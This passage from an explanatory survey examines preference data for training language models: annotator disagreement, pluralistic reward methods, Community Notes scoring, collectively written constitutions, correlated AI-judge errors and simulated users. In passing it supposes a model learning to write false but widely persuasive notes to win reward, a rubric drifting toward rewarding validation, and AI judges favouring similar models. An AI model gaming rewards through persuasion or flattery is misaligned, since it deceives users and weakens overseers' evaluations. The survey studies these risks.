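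In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators each chose one of four verdicts for every sample. All three agreed on 39% of the samples and all three differed on 8%, so two annotators agreed about 57% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guesses. The researchers call this highly consistent, which is fair compared with guessing, but on many samples the verdict still depends on which annotator gives it.

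Outsiders can't calculate such figures for the leading commercial models. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Published datasets often omit the information too. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 first gave only the mean of each response's scores, and a later update added the individual annotations. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that all preference datasets should include each annotator's labels, because a narrow choice of annotators can bias a model as it can bias a survey.

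#### Disagreement that isn't error

The pooling formula treats every difference between raters as a mistake, which is often wrong. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. They counted preferences as diverging if annotators chose different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. Preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

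The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why people had disagreed. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. In one example, someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and both replies are reasonable, but one is 356 words long and the other 53. Factual and other errors contributed to only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. These causes are the researchers' interpretations, and the researchers agreed with each other only moderately about them.

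A standard reward model hides such differences. When the researchers trained models on the annotators' majority choice, the models favoured one response about as strongly when people had disagreed as when they had agreed. Training on every annotator's choice didn't solve this.

### What happens when developers keep the disagreement?

Suppose someone who has lost a relative asks a chat model for comfort. Seven raters in ten give a secular reply 8 points out of 10, while the other three, who are religious, give it 2. A reply that mentions both faith and time gets 6 from everyone. The secular reply has the higher average, 6.2 to 6, so a reward model that learns only averages will score it higher, and that score won't show that three in ten raters dislike it.

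Early methods handle disagreement among raters at different stages. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) predicts how each annotator would label an item and lets the developer choose which kinds of people sit on a simulated jury. For a question about grief, a developer could give religious people half the seats. This makes the weighting explicit, though the developer still decides it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) has the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each response. The secular reply would have a wide range and the mixed reply a narrow one, so the developer could prefer the mixed reply as safer.

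*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) learns a separate reward for each of several groups, then trains the policy to maximise

the lowest average reward of any group.

In the example, the secular reply gets 2 from its least satisfied group and the mixed reply gets 6, so training favours the mixed reply. The approach is attractive for questions of value, but it can do harm when the groups disagree about a fact. If one group is shoppers who believe the discount is 40%, the method would protect their preference for the answer $300.

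#### More recent results

*Diverging Preferences* also trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores. These models scored 0.16 higher than standard ones at distinguishing pairs of responses that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) similarly trained AI judges to predict the distribution of people's preferences instead of a single correct label.

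Identifying disagreement doesn't show that keeping it produces a better policy. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) tested this more directly by training models on the same kind of ratings, combined in five ways, and measuring how much less toxic the models became than a control model:

| How the researchers combined ratings | Change in toxicity |
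|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged them | −0.229 |
| Took the majority's verdict | −0.158 |
| Picked one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Used only unanimous verdicts | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating was about 53% more effective at reducing toxicity than taking a majority vote. But averaging the ratings did almost as well, so most of the gain seems to come from counting minority ratings at all rather than from preserving the spread of opinion. Requiring unanimity did poorly, perhaps partly because it discards training data. The experiment measured only toxicity, so it doesn't show whether people with unusual views were happier with the model.

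*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models that predict each annotator separately, as jury learning does, worked better for annotators who agreed more with others. Having more labels from a particular annotator made no significant difference. A simulated jury may therefore represent its dissenting members badly even if it gives them enough seats.

A further problem, raised in *Hidden Consensus* (2026), is that a method can take account of many views and still train the policy towards one selected answer. A reply to the bereaved user has to be secular, religious or mixed. The developer can keep all the ratings until an answer has to be selected, but must then choose one or defer to the user's own wishes.

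### Raters can only choose from what they see

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue that adding raters isn't enough if the responses they compare are all alike. If neither reply to the bereaved user mentions faith, the raters' choices can't show that some people would have wanted a reply that did.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, tested this with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. In every country, people's choices varied widely between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression. The English replies of 21 language models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, and matched only 41% of people's preference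 scores. When a model wrote four replies independently, an average of only 15% of sets included a traditional one.

Their solution is to ask one model for four replies that "represent diverse values", which makes each reply less likely to resemble the others. This raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60%. They then trained models to favour each of the four values in turn. With independently written replies, the trained models beat the originals barely more often than chance, even when the replies came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied replies, they won 70 to 90% of the time. An AI judge both chose the preferred replies and scored the results, so the experiments show that training needs variety but not that people would notice the improvement.

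#### How the Community Alignment dataset was collected

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. A data-labelling platform recruited the annotators and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They chose one of four candidate replies to each message. In the first turn, three of these came from the request for varied replies and the fourth was a Llama model's default reply. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts. The annotators supplied the rest and wrote all the later messages in the conversations, which lasted two to four turns.

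The dataset can be used to study dependence on individual annotators because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas the older HH-RLHF dataset has one annotator per prompt. The typical annotator also completed 26 conversations, enough to look for personal habits. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them. Subsets totaling 2,215 annotators are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but the full pool is not.

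Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three datasets, and this one also had the smallest preference for agreement. The mix of raters is only one of several possible reasons.

### Rewarding agreement between opposed groups

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, pools ratings differently. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note widely only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

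Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that predicts how user u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and i_u is how generously this user tends to rate. The factors f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which in practice runs roughly from left to right. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score, which covers the approval that viewpoint can't explain.

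Suppose 80% of each note's raters are on the left, with a factor of −1, and 20% are on the right, with a factor of +1. Let μ be 0.5 and ignore differences in generosity. All the left-wing raters find the first note helpful (1) and all the right-wing raters find it unhelpful (0), so its average is 0.8. The formula fits these ratings exactly when f_n is −0.5 and i_n is 0. The second note averages 0.7 from each side, so its f_n is 0 and its i_n is 0.2. The second note ranks higher despite its lower average, and recruiting more left-wing raters wouldn't raise the first note's i_n.

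The real system also pulls i_n towards zero, so a note needs a reasonable number of ratings to score well. This limits the influence of any one rater, and the formula limits the influence of any one political side. But if people on both sides believe that two 20% discounts add up to 40% off, a note that confirms the mistake can still score well.

#### From choosing notes to training a model

Li and colleagues proposed using such scores as a reward, which they call *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft note, and i_n would be calculated from those predictions. Training would then make the language model more likely to write notes with a high i_n. Unlike ordinary RLHF, this would not reward a note for pleasing one side at the expense of the other.

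The 2025 paper contains no experiment. It warns that a model could learn to write false notes that persuade everyone, or could settle on a bland style that offends nobody. To counter the second risk, the researchers suggest also rewarding notes that try something new. The method of the same name in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), by contrast, takes its community feedback from citations and doesn't require opposed groups to agree.

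Training of this general kind is now in use. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe an AI system that proposes notes on X. One of the system's two writers is a version of the company's Grok model trained further on Community Notes data about what people found helpful. In June 2026, the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved for wide display.

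These figures don't show how well the training works, because the system also uses an ordinary Grok model, a model that picks promising posts, and several filters that reject weak drafts. Miller and colleagues don't separate the effect of the training from the effects of these other parts. The system also deletes notes that another model predicts will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time but gives the first few raters more influence over which notes survive.

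An AI writer may not need such training to win approval from both sides. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI writer on X for three months, using searches, written instructions and quality filters. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts, using ratings from 42,521 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, and left-leaning raters did much the same. The estimated advantage was only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters, which an average over all raters would have hidden.

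People still decide which notes appear. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a newer feature in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. The ratings are only a proxy for accuracy, though Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate.

### Many people write the rules and one model applies them

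A developer can also consult people about principles instead of responses. In *constitutional AI*, a method from Anthropic, an AI judge compares responses according to a list of principles, and its choices replace human ratings in part of the training. The developer normally writes the list. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues instead asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on each other's proposals online. They turned the proposals with wide support into a constitution and trained a model on it.

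The researchers also trained a comparable model on Anthropic's own constitution. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. This is evidence that changing who writes the rules can affect a model without making it less capable, but it comes from one public consultation in one country.

No single participant could determine the rules, whereas one person could determine most rubrics. But the signal still depends on how the AI judge interprets the rules. If the public votes for both honesty and supportiveness, the judge has to decide which matters more when the shopper asks whether $300 is right, and it will decide the same way for every similar prompt. The supportiveness rubric that Claude Opus wrote for Meta's experiment shows how far an AI model's interpretation of an appealing value can go towards rewarding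 validation. Researchers could measure this dependence by giving the same public rules to several judges and comparing the trained models.

### Are several AI judges better than one?

Asking one judge the same question ten times reduces its random variation but doesn't correct its consistent mistakes. Using ten different models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would match 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These results are for answering questions, but a model that gets a question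 wrong is likely to reward the same wrong answer when it acts as a judge.

Judges may also favour models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. A judge from the same family as the policy could therefore report an improvement that an unrelated judge would not. In the tutoring experiment by Shani and colleagues, for example, a Google model judged lessons by other Google models.

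Different models also write similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". Most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. For any two models, the average similarity in meaning between their answers was between 71% and 82% by a standard measure. Reward models and AI judges also matched human ratings less well when 25 annotators were divided about responses of similar quality. The study didn't test whether different models make the same mistakes when they act as judges.

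AI judges are more reliable on questions that people easily agree on. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each response and all agreed on about a quarter of them. On those, an AI judge scored 0.93 out of 1 for matching the people's yes-or-no verdict, but only 0.63 on a finer scale. It did worse on responses that people disagreed on, where replacing a varied group with one judge also loses the most information.

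*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives an example of different automatic judges sharing a bias. A model answered 87 people's own queries with and without access to personal details about them. When the model had ordinary instructions about using the details, people preferred the personalized reply 39% of the time and the other reply 42%, with the rest tied. An AI judge and several ready-made reward models chose the personalized reply substantially more often than people did. On pairs where people had a clear preference, the AI judge predicted it 59.6% of the time and the reward models averaged 58.8%, while a model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%. Adding another ready-made judge would probably have done little to correct the shared preference for personalization, but training on a modest number of participants' judgements did correct it.

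If AI judges' errors had a correlation of 0.6, ten judges would leave 64% of one judge's error variance (see the earlier table). Two human raters whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would leave less, at 60%. These correlations are only illustrative. None of these studies measures the correlation between judges' errors during training, so we can't use them to work out how many AI judges are equivalent to one independent person.

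### Does a crowd of simulated users count as many people?

A developer can have one language model play a thousand users by giving it a thousand different descriptions, but the simulated users all share that model's knowledge and habits. If the model correctly calculates that two successive 20% discounts make 36%, its simulated shoppers may rarely make the mistake that real shoppers do, unless the developer tells them to. Hindsight simulation in the shop experiments had even less variety, since one model, Llama 3.1 70B, supplied all the training feedback.

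Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, report that simulated users tend to behave like one generic user, and that assistants trained on them do badly with people the simulation represents poorly. They suspected that this happens partly because a simulator fills any gaps in its user descriptions with its own assumptions.

To test this, the researchers had a model read a conversation and describe the user's task and behaviour. A simulator then played that user in a new conversation, and an AI judge scored how closely the behaviour matched the original, from 1 to 10. The first descriptions scored 3.4 on average. The researchers then told the describing model what the simulation had got wrong and let it revise its description. One revision raised the score to 4.9, and ten raised it to 6.1. They also trained a small model to write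 better descriptions without this feedback, and the simulated users it described differed more from one another.

Better descriptions can make a simulated crowd more varied, but an average of 6.1 still leaves a large gap. In the evaluation, GPT-5.4 mini played both the user and the assistant and also judged the likeness, although the researchers checked its judgements against people's. The method also needs a real conversation to copy, so it can't show how someone missing from the data, such as a person who has never used a chat model, would react.

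### Who judged in the experiments?

The table covers the main methods described so far. "Measured" means researchers compared different raters, judges or rule-writers. "Partly" means the result also had to satisfy a person, test or judge that had not supplied the training signal. This can expose a rater's quirks but doesn't show how much a different rater would have changed the model. "Assumed" means neither condition was met.

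| Method | Who or what judged in training | Independent people behind the signal | Dependence on single raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF (InstructGPT) | Contractors | About 40 | Measured: agreement between raters, and predictions for new raters |
| Hindsight simulation | Llama 3.1 70B | None | Partly: 200 people tried the chatbots |
| Forecasts scored by results | Events | None needed | Does not arise |
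| Engagement on the Chai app | Earlier users' behaviour | Many users of one app | Partly: new users tried the result |
| MONA | AI judges and automatic rewards | None | Partly: separate tests of the programs |
| Comparing whole lessons | A model trained on Gemini Ultra's choices | None | Partly: a smaller AI judge in testing |
| REFUEL | The reward model ArmoRM | None directly | Partly: GPT-4 judged the test |
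| CollabLLM | Task measures and an AI judge | None | Partly: 201 people tried the assistants |
| Step labels in mathematics | Human labellers | One team | Partly: known answers scored the result |
| Choosing comparisons by uncertainty | One reward model | None directly | Assumed: the same model judged the test |
| Self-distillation from follow-ups | Users' next messages | Users in about 14,000 conversations | Partly: outside tests |
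| Votes and hints (OpenClaw-RL) | An AI judge reading simulated users | None | Assumed |
| Nightly training from reactions | Small models reading simulated users | None | Measured: results changed greatly with the judge |
| Reward for resisting pressure | A small language-inference model | None | Partly: outside tests |
| Verifiable rewards | A program | Whoever wrote the key or tests | Does not arise, but the key can be wrong |
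| Fact checks by web search | AI models | None directly | Partly: different models checked the test |
| Rubrics | One AI judge | None directly | Measured in later work: two judges and a panel of three |
| Collective Constitutional AI | An AI judge | About 1,000, for the rules only | Measured for the rule-writers, assumed for the judge |
| Training on Community Notes | Volunteer raters | Tens of thousands | Limited by the scoring formula, but its effect on the trained model is assumed |
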